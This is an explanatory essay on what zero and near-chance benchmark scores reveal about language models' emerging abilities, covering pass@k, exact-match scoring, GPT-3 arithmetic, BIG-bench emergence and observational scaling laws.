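# What complete failure and partial success reveal about an AI model's emerging abilities

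## What a score of zero and an occasional success can each show

Researchers judge what an AI model can do mainly by setting it tasks and counting how many it solves. Very low scores are hard to interpret because complete failure and occasional success can each have several causes. People tend to take complete failure to mean that the model lacks the ability, and occasional success to mean that the ability is forming and that a bigger model or better training data will make it reliable. Either conclusion may be right, but only some of the possible causes support it.

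### Where a model's abilities come from

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and predict what comes next. Each contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats pretraining as the source of the intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the base model further, using worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement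 learning teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant, among other things.

In AI research, "scale" refers to three quantities listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022): the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and training a large model takes more than 10^23 of them.

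Developers track pretraining with a single number, the pretraining loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the pieces that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the true next piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, and a perplexity (the loss with the logarithm undone) of 8. Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, along curves that researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude, and developers use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

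Loss can fall smoothly with scale without falling steadily over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. It is also hard to translate a loss figure into performance on tasks. In *GPT 3*, a long record of experiments with OpenAI's model of that name, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) found it hard to say what a drop of 0.1 bits per character would mean for users.

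### Emergent abilities

On some tasks, models perform near-randomly until they reach a certain scale, then perform well above random. Wei and colleagues named these cases emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. By their account, nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that this definition is the most common in the academic literature. They prefer a stricter one, which requires a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Under that definition, a sudden jump in a benchmark score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue have never been tested against it.

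The 2022 definition assumes the first of the two inferences, because it treats a near-random score as absence of the ability. Some of the evidence in the same paper fits poorly with this. For six emergent tasks from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answer. The loss improved in small models whose scores were still near random, so something relevant to the task was getting better without changing the score.

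Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show why it matters to interpret a chance-level score correctly. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was responsible and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, so Wei and colleagues credited scale. Branwen, however, reported that better prompts raised GPT-3's score above 70%. If so, the ability was already present at 175 billion parameters, and PaLM's threshold marks the scale at which a model can do the task despite a poor prompt.

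Some cases also fit the second inference. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research, systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Branwen had to read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, but only about five by its successor, GPT-3. However, people pick such examples after the fact, and they are less likely to report a success rate that stayed at 20%.

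### What a zero can mean

The simplest explanation for a score of zero is that the model lacks the ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of English speakers who fail to understand a Mandarin sentence because they don't know Mandarin. A more accommodating test would not help them.

Another possibility is that the model can solve the task, but too rarely for the sample to catch it. Let p be the success rate, the probability that one attempt solves the task. If attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

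p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember 3/n when a series of operations showed no complications, but only for series of more than 30. The exact formula is better for short series. It gives an upper bound on the success rate of 22% after zero successes in 12 attempts, 9.5% after zero in 30, and 3% after zero in 100. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a quantum-computing paper that also reports a zero, points out that resampling the data does not get around this uncertainty, because a bootstrap on a list of zeros returns only zeros.

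The same formula also shows how easily a tester can miss a weak ability. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail 12 attempts in a row with probability 89%, and 100 in a row with probability 37%. Getting the chance of missing the ability below 5% takes 299 attempts, and few evaluators make that many at one problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the 299 figure for tests of harmful behaviour.

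A model can also make real progress and still score zero because of how a test is scored. If a test gives credit only for an answer that matches the reference exactly, a long answer with one slip scores the same as gibberish. This is the usual criticism of early tests of GPT-3's arithmetic. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) describes a more ordinary case from an earlier experiment, in which models had to rewrite a text while replacing certain words by rule. A program compared the output with the reference line by line. Once a model lost its place, the program marked every later replacement as a failure, including any that were correct.

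Finally, the model may have the ability, but the tester may fail to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, which includes prompts, tools and light extra training. Branwen gives the example of French-to-English translation, where GPT-3 did worse with ten worked examples in the prompt than with just the labels "French" and "English", apparently because the examples looked like a story to continue. Kaur concludes more generally that a measured success rate always depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule and the evaluator's sampling method, as well as the model. Changing any of these three can change the rate while the model stays the same.

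### What partial success can mean

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test of 100 problems. It may solve 50 of them every time and the rest never, or it may solve each of the 100 on half of its attempts. A single run cannot distinguish the two cases, but ten attempts at each problem will. In the first case, the model still solves only 50 problems, while in the second it solves nearly all 100 at least once.

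A model that solves every problem half the time calls for a different forecast from one that always solves the same half of the problems. The first can already produce complete solutions to every problem, but not consistently. The second model's results are no evidence that it can solve the remaining problems, which may simply be harder.

The average number of steps a model completes in a long task doesn't show whether small improvements would help it finish the whole task. "The Last Ones", which the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models, is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 in at least one of ten attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?* (2026). A model with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps would complete them all only 3.4% of the time, so small gains per step could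 raise that rate a lot. A model that reliably completes 31 steps but always fails the last would score zero on the whole task, however much it improved on the other 31.

### Pass@k and the level of chance

The standard measure of occasional success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves the task. For a single task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. In practice researchers do not know p. They draw n attempts, count the c that succeed, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in 20 attempts, half of the possible sets of ten include it, and the estimate of pass@10 is 50%. The method comes from OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a code-writing model, and it assumes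 that the attempts are independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. For a whole benchmark, researchers compute the figure for each problem and then average. Putting the average success rate into the formula would give the wrong answer, as the two models that score 50% show.

Pass@k grows quickly with k, and it grows for guessers too:

| Source of answers | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
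| Model with a 1% success rate | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Random guess among 20 options | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Random guess among 4 options | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Papers differ on what a high pass@k score at large k means. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere in the model's range of outputs. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. No single cutoff can suit every test, because this risk depends on the score that random guessing would earn. When the answer is free-form, such as a long number, that score is close to zero and even a large k is fairly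 safe. When a question has four options, ten attempts are already too many. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which compares models by their pass@k curves, leaves out pure multiple-choice tests.

Testers can lower the chance of a correct guess or require more than one success. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of five four-option questions into one list of 20, which cuts the chance of guessing any one answer from 25% to 5%. Pooling also removes the credit a model earns by ruling out implausible options without recognising the right one. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) asks each question several times and requires consistent correct answers. A model that made a fresh random guess among five options on each attempt would get six or more right out of ten only 0.6% of the time. But a model that always chose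 the second option would be right every time on any question where that option was correct.

### Is success better evidence than failure?

Branwen wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A model can fail because of a bad prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, so another prompt might work where one failed. Researchers later went further with Google's video model Veo 3, counting any success as evidence of an ability.

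Firestone reached a similar position from cognitive science, which separates competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does when tested). Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. When infants drop their toys, the likely cause is poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

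Kaur quantifies this by comparing the hypothesis that a model can produce some output under some form of elicitation with the hypothesis that it cannot. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds in favour of "can" by 1/ε. When the output is rare, a run of failures hardly changes the odds. Success is therefore much stronger evidence than failure about whether a model can ever do something, but this asymmetry does not extend to how often the model does it. For example, if an evaluator makes 520 attempts to decide between success rates of 1% and 0.5%, exactly one success favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because the higher rate would have produced about five.

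Failure can also be strong evidence that an ability is absent, if the test would probably have brought it out. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone considers this failure far more telling than the failure to speak, but allows that an even more accommodating test might reverse the result. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on models with an ability and 10% of the time on models without it, one failure cuts the odds of the ability by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that if a fixed set of prompts draws out the behaviour once in 1,000 tries from models with the ability and once in 2,000 from models without it, about 4,400 failures are needed to cut the odds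 as much.

A success is strong evidence only if ε is small, and often it is not. For one guess among four options, ε is 0.25, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by four at most. For the best of ten guesses, ε is 0.94, and a success is almost no evidence. Repeating the test on fresh questions helps rule out lucky guesses, but it is less effective against shortcuts. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay on such claims, describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs partly by detecting a ruler in the picture, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. That system would keep succeeding on new photographs taken in the same way. Memorised answers, by contrast, are right every time on the old question, so repeating it only makes the evidence look better. The tester has to change the question to detect memorisation.

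## Multi-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 and the effect of partial credit

Arithmetic gave researchers some of the earliest evidence that language models could gain an ability suddenly as they grew. It is also a clean test because a program can generate unlimited new problems, each with one right answer that a random guess will rarely hit. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each on the same ten arithmetic tasks. Eight tasks covered addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits, and the other two covered two-digit multiplication and short expressions such as 6+(4×8).

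### The GPT-3 results

Each test had 2,000 random questions in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted. One right answer was worth 0.05%, so that was the lowest score above zero. With 50 worked examples in the prompt, Brown and colleagues recorded these scores for addition (the table leaves out two of the smaller models):

| Parameters | Up to 2 digits | Up to 3 digits | Up to 4 digits | Up to 5 digits |
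|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.40% | 0.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% |

Subtraction followed much the same pattern. The largest model solved 29% of the multiplications and 21% of the short expressions, while no smaller model reached 10% on either.

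To check for memorised answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. However, the search could only catch problems written in one of two standard forms. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that language models' arithmetic scores correlate strongly with how often the numbers appear in text. GPT-3 may therefore have relied on familiar numbers even in problems that were new to it.

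Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used three-digit addition as a leading example of an ability that appears abruptly. Accuracy is below 1% in every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, then reaches 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. They described a "hockey stick" graph in which the ability appears "after several orders of magnitude of nothing". They argued that overall loss can still fall smoothly because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. They worried that harmful abilities could arrive in the same way, without any sign in smaller models.

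From smallest to largest, the six smallest models got only 3, 9, 6, 11, 15 and 18 of the 2,000 three-digit additions right. A model that always answered 999, the most common sum, would get about two right. The smallest model barely beat that, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the largest of the six, clearly did. Its score of 0.9% could come from having learned a good part of addition, since a model that worked out the leading digits and guessed the last two would be right about 1% of the time.

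The gap between model sizes and the number of examples in the prompt also made the final jump look steeper. OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step in size was thirteenfold, while each earlier step was less than threefold. With one worked example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model did better on three-digit addition (15.4% instead of 8.4%) and the largest model did worse (65.5% instead of 80.4%). The last step therefore multiplied the score by about four with one example and by nearly ten with 50.

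### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had produced the jump. Their argument starts from the loss. A model writes its answer as a series of tokens, the pieces of text that it predicts one at a time. Suppose that the average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example along the curve

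loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the model's probability for the right token,

p = e^(−loss)

which rises smoothly as well. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that a test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent,

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

A test that counted wrong tokens instead would find about L(1 − p) of them. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores behave very differently:

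| Probability that each token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row adds 0.2 to p and removes one wrong token. Exact-match accuracy hardly changes between the first two rows, then climbs from 3% to 59% over the last three. Someone who saw only that column could easily conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task around p = 0.5.

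Small test sets strengthen the effect. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.2, a model gets all five tokens right only 0.032% of the time. On a test of 2,000 questions, it would have a slightly better than even chance of scoring zero, and a tester would need about 9,400 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. When a model adds two numbers, for instance, a missed carry makes the next digit wrong. This concentrates the wrong tokens in fewer answers, so the model gets more whole answers right than p^L implies. The formula is still a useful approximation, but it can't give exact predictions.

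### Scoring the same answers twice

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one.

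As the models grew, exact-match scores on four- or five-digit answers jumped, while scores based on token edit distance improved gradually. Each extra digit in the answer reduced exact-match accuracy by a similar factor and increased edit distance by a similar amount, roughly as the formula predicts. The outputs were identical, so only the scoring could explain the difference between the two curves.

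They also generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance on both tasks, even with exact match. This is direct evidence that a zero on a small arithmetic test can hide a low but real success rate. The zeros for five-digit addition in the GPT-3 table could hide one too, since zero successes in 2,000 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15%. If each answer had five digits and each digit were a separate token, a model could get 27% of the digits right and still have a success rate that low, whereas guessing would get about 10% right. GPT-3's tokens often covered several digits, so these figures are only illustrative.

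### Which metrics produce jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models credited with emergent abilities, so they analyzed published results on BIG-bench. They first used an automatic score that compares a model family's total change in performance with its typical change from one size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps under this score. They then checked a hand-made list of emergent abilities by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on the subject, and found jumps under only 4 of the 39 metrics.

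More than 92% of the abilities on that list appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade awards 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 if it does not. On a question with two options, a model's score stays at 0 as its probability for the right one rises from 10% to 49%, then becomes 1 at 51%. The jumps in performance disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored some of these tasks for LaMDA, a family of Google models, with the Brier score, which in the two-option case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option.

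The count of metrics is weaker evidence than the re-scoring, because if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that some jumps may be flukes, since there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They estimate about a million, although their own figures (at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families) multiply to roughly 90,000. Even 90,000 is enough for a few curves to jump by chance.

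In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, to their knowledge, nobody had reported emergent abilities there. They trained small networks of different sizes called autoencoders, which compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they changed the score to the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single characters, but their score jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

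These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but they cannot prove that metrics created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that metrics explain every jump, and say that some emergent abilities might be genuine.

### Whether partial credit measures the ability

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (Wei, 2023). He accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but argued that users often care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding that credit would be arbitrary.

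Token edit distance ignores how far a wrong answer is from the right one numerically. If the right answer is 378 and each digit is a token, 376 and 978 both have one wrong token, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. A model can also improve its edit distance without getting any better at addition, by learning how many digits the answer should have. A smooth rise in partial credit therefore doesn't always mean that the model is learning the task.

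However, Wei's point does not undermine the claim that the metric can cause the jump. A calculator that gets four digits out of five right is useless, but it may be much closer to working than one that prints random digits. Exact match measures whether a model is useful now, but someone who wants advance warning needs to know how close it is to being useful. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending smooth metrics for forecasting and saying that anyone who prefers a sharp metric may need a lot of test data.

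### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei's stronger objection is that some jumps remain under smooth metrics. On a BIG-bench task of transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss on the correct answer has a large kink as models grow. Wei also plotted several BIG-bench metrics that award partial credit, and they rose sharply at the same model size. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the literature still contains discontinuities in single-step tasks and under continuous metrics. The p^L argument cannot explain a jump in a one-token answer, because p^1 equals p.

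A study of a much simpler problem supports this objection. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Barak, 2023) describes earlier work by Boaz Barak and colleagues on networks that learn parity, which is whether certain bits of an input contain an odd or even number of 1s. During training, the error and the loss both dropped abruptly, even though the loss is a continuous measure. Only the network's internal weights on the relevant bits showed more gradual progress, so partial credit for the output would have given little warning in this case.

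The original GPT-3 scores also contain a jump that the formula does not remove. If every three-digit addition had a three-digit answer, the per-digit accuracy would be the cube root of the exact-match score. That gives 11% for the smallest model and 21% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is more than 50 times as large. Doubling the size to 13 billion parameters raises the figure to 44%, and it reaches 93% at 175 billion. The implied per-digit accuracy therefore starts to rise much faster between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Treating the answers as four digits long changes the percentages but does not remove this sharp rise.

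This is a rough calculation, since real errors are not independent. But Schaeffer and colleagues could easily have missed such a bend. They report that OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 at the time (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters), and almost any rise looks smooth when there is no model between the last two.

Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes later work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once pretraining loss passes a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence suggests that scoring rules exaggerate many jumps and create some of them, but that a few remain under every metric researchers have tried.

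### From partial credit to a forecast

Even when a model's partial-credit score improves smoothly, it is hard to use that score to predict when the model will get whole answers right. Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. A coach who measures the jumps can estimate when the athlete will succeed, but only because the coach knows how high the hurdle is.

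Arithmetic is a favourable case because anyone can count the digits in the answer and check each one. Barak argues that nobody knows how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts before solving them. A developer may then be able to predict a new model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model with a tenth of the computation can already do.

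The forecast is also very sensitive to errors in p, because small differences per step compound over a long task. With 50 independent steps, a model finishes the task 8% of the time if p is 95%, and 61% of the time if p is 99%.

According to Wei, a successful forecast would require measuring loss and accuracy in small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and then translating that loss into an exact-match score. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. The 2022 paper found that loss improved while scores were still near chance, but could not use that improvement to predict when accuracy would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not solved the problem either, because they did not explain how to predict which metrics would improve abruptly, or when.

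The small models' few successes were a reason to doubt that they had learned nothing, but they were not enough to predict the largest model's score. On a graph with logarithmic axes, extending a straight line from the smallest GPT-3 model's three-digit addition score through that of the 6.7-billion-parameter model gives about 4% at 175 billion parameters. The actual score was 80%. On other tasks, extrapolation can even get the direction of change wrong. Wei gives examples in which performance falls over several increases in model size before it suddenly jumps.

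### What later models needed

The ability to add depends on more than size, and it can appear in models with far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a model made by training the much smaller GPT-2 on arithmetic problems with the numbers split into separate digits. Calculon reached high accuracy on the four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 had mostly failed. Multiplication remained difficult, which suggests that a better format removed one obstacle but not all of them.

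General-purpose models have since become much better at addition without special arithmetic training. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on simple addition, and all scored at least 98.5%. One of them, OLMo 2 7B, scored 99%, while the GPT-3 model of about the same size got 12% on two-digit addition and 0.9% on three-digit addition. The tests used different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large for parameter count to be the main explanation.

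GPT-3 solved some longer sums before other models could solve them reliably, which fits the view that occasional success is a sign of a forming ability. But a high score on some sums does not show that a model has learned addition in general. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds numbers of up to nine digits, and concluded that it had not learned general rules. For a model like that, accuracy on three-digit sums is a poor predictor of accuracy on eight-digit sums.

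## BIG-bench: forecasting from models barely above chance

Arithmetic is a single skill, so we can't learn from it how often a score near chance comes before a jump. BIG-bench covers many more skills, with 204 tasks ranging from Swahili proverbs to chess. Srivastava and several hundred co-authors introduced it in 2022 in *Beyond the Imitation Game*. They chose tasks they expected to be too hard for the models of the time, so many scores were close to chance.

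Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand according to how scores changed with scale:

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until GPT-3 or LaMDA, then well above | 25 |
| Near chance until PaLM, then well above | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
| Other (for example, noisy or falling) | 40 |

Before PaLM, every model had scored near chance on 87 of these tasks. PaLM beat chance on 42 of them (48%) and not on the other 45, so a prediction from the earlier scores that the next big model would fail would have been wrong about half the time. Scale was not the only reason for these gains, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 of the 42 tasks with fewer parameters and less training computation than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain some of this.

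### Measuring how sudden a jump is

Srivastava and colleagues proposed two measures of a scaling curve. Let y₁, y₂, … be the scores of a model family from smallest to largest, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest comes from the larger model. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

If the scores rise in equal steps, linearity and breakthroughness both equal the number of steps. If most steps are tiny and one is huge, the huge step raises the mean but not the median, so linearity falls and breakthroughness rises sharply. GPT-3's eight scores on three-digit addition have a linearity of 2.9 and a breakthroughness of about 320, whereas equal steps would give 7 for both.

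Breakthroughness is sensitive to small changes in scores because it depends on the small steps as much as the big one. In the GPT-3 case the median step was 0.25 percentage points, or five questions out of 2,000. On a test of 100 questions, most of the small models would probably have scored zero, so the median step could have been zero and the breakthroughness infinite. The measure can also miss obvious jumps. The 2023 critique by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100 on essentially this measure. Berti and colleagues object to that threshold and suggest that 20 to 100 might also qualify, but their own example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, gets only 8.5.

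A scaling curve can also jump by luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on counting and addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Some seeds produced nearly straight scaling curves and others sudden jumps. At intermediate sizes, the models split into those that could handle longer problems than they had trained on and those that could not, and the successful share grew gradually with size. The split remained with a continuous measure based on loss. Developers usually train one large model per size, so a score near chance may come from an unlucky run at a size where other runs would have succeeded.

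### Legal moves before checkmates

One BIG-bench task gives the moves of a chess game and asks for a move that delivers checkmate immediately. The task description, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, lists several abilities it requires, including keeping track of the board and avoiding illegal moves. Srivastava and colleagues found that models learned to give legal moves before they could find checkmates. The sorting by Wei and colleagues fits this finding. Scores on a separate task on tracking the state of a chess game rose smoothly, while no model beat chance at finding checkmates.

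It is tempting to treat legal moves as a sign that checkmates will follow. However, the success rate is a product of two factors:

P(checkmate) = P(legal move) × P(checkmate, given a legal move)

The first factor can rise a lot without the second improving. A middlegame position typically has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a player who knew the rules but moved at random would find the only mating move about 3% of the time.

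*Galactica* (2022) describes a family of science models whose training data included 19,426 chess games. Accuracy at finding checkmates rose from 0.54% at 125 million parameters to 3.03% at 120 billion. Random legal moves would achieve about 3%, so the largest model may have learned more of the rules and nothing about checkmate. Counting its legal moves would help to show whether this is the case or whether it has begun to learn to find checkmates.

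More relevant training data can help far smaller models. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) describes two models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, trained on chess examples. Researchers tested them on 1,000 problems and scored legal moves separately from legal moves that gave check or checkmate. Both models did reasonably well on both scores. Giving check is easier than giving checkmate, so the results don't prove these models could solve the BIG-bench task, but they suggest that size was not the main obstacle to learning the basics.

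### Probabilities below the threshold

Partial success can also show up in the probabilities a model assigns to answers. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss was falling while scores were still near chance. In LaMDA models, this happened at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

Three of the tasks, including unscrambling a word, required written answers. On these tasks, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where scores began to rise sharply. The other three were multiple-choice, and their results are harder to interpret because the average loss on the *wrong* answers fell as well. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities.

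This can happen without any learning. Suppose that a model answers a set of two-option questions by picking an option at random each time and giving it a probability of 99%. Its average loss on the correct answer is 2.3. If it gave each option 50% instead, the loss would drop to 0.69, although the model would be no better at identifying the correct answer. The average loss on the wrong answer would drop by the same amount.

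The gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers is therefore a better sign of progress on multiple-choice tests than the loss on the right answer alone. In all three multiple-choice tasks, accuracy rose substantially at the scale where these averages separated. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports the same pattern in 12 BIG-bench tasks with steady improvement and 6 with breakthroughs.

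### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) argues that some jumps in performance look discontinuous because researchers have tested too few models. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of computation, a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden jump.

Suppose, for example, that accuracy follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and that each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 150. If accuracy reaches 50% midway between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs on a logarithmic scale, five models would score as follows:

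| Training computation (FLOPs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.0004% |
| 10^21 | 0.06% |
| 10^22 | 8% |
| 10^23 | 92% |
| 10^24 | 99.9% |

The graph would seem to jump between the third and fourth models. Three more models, evenly spaced between those two, would score 22%, 50% and 78%, and the graph would then show a smooth curve.

Few developers can afford to train that many large models, so Ruan and colleagues used public ones. They described each model by its scores on standard benchmarks instead of its training computation, because some model families get much more ability out of the same amount of computation than others. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best account for the differences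 between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on these three dimensions, the forecast for a new task is

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

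Ruan and colleagues estimated α and the β values from weaker models only, then predicted the scores of stronger ones. They tested this on four BIG-bench tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian. For word unscrambling and Persian questions, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs) and held out the other 30. On the arithmetic tasks, too many of the weaker models were already near perfect, so Ruan and colleagues cut the computation limit to a quarter and removed a benchmark of school maths problems from the inputs.

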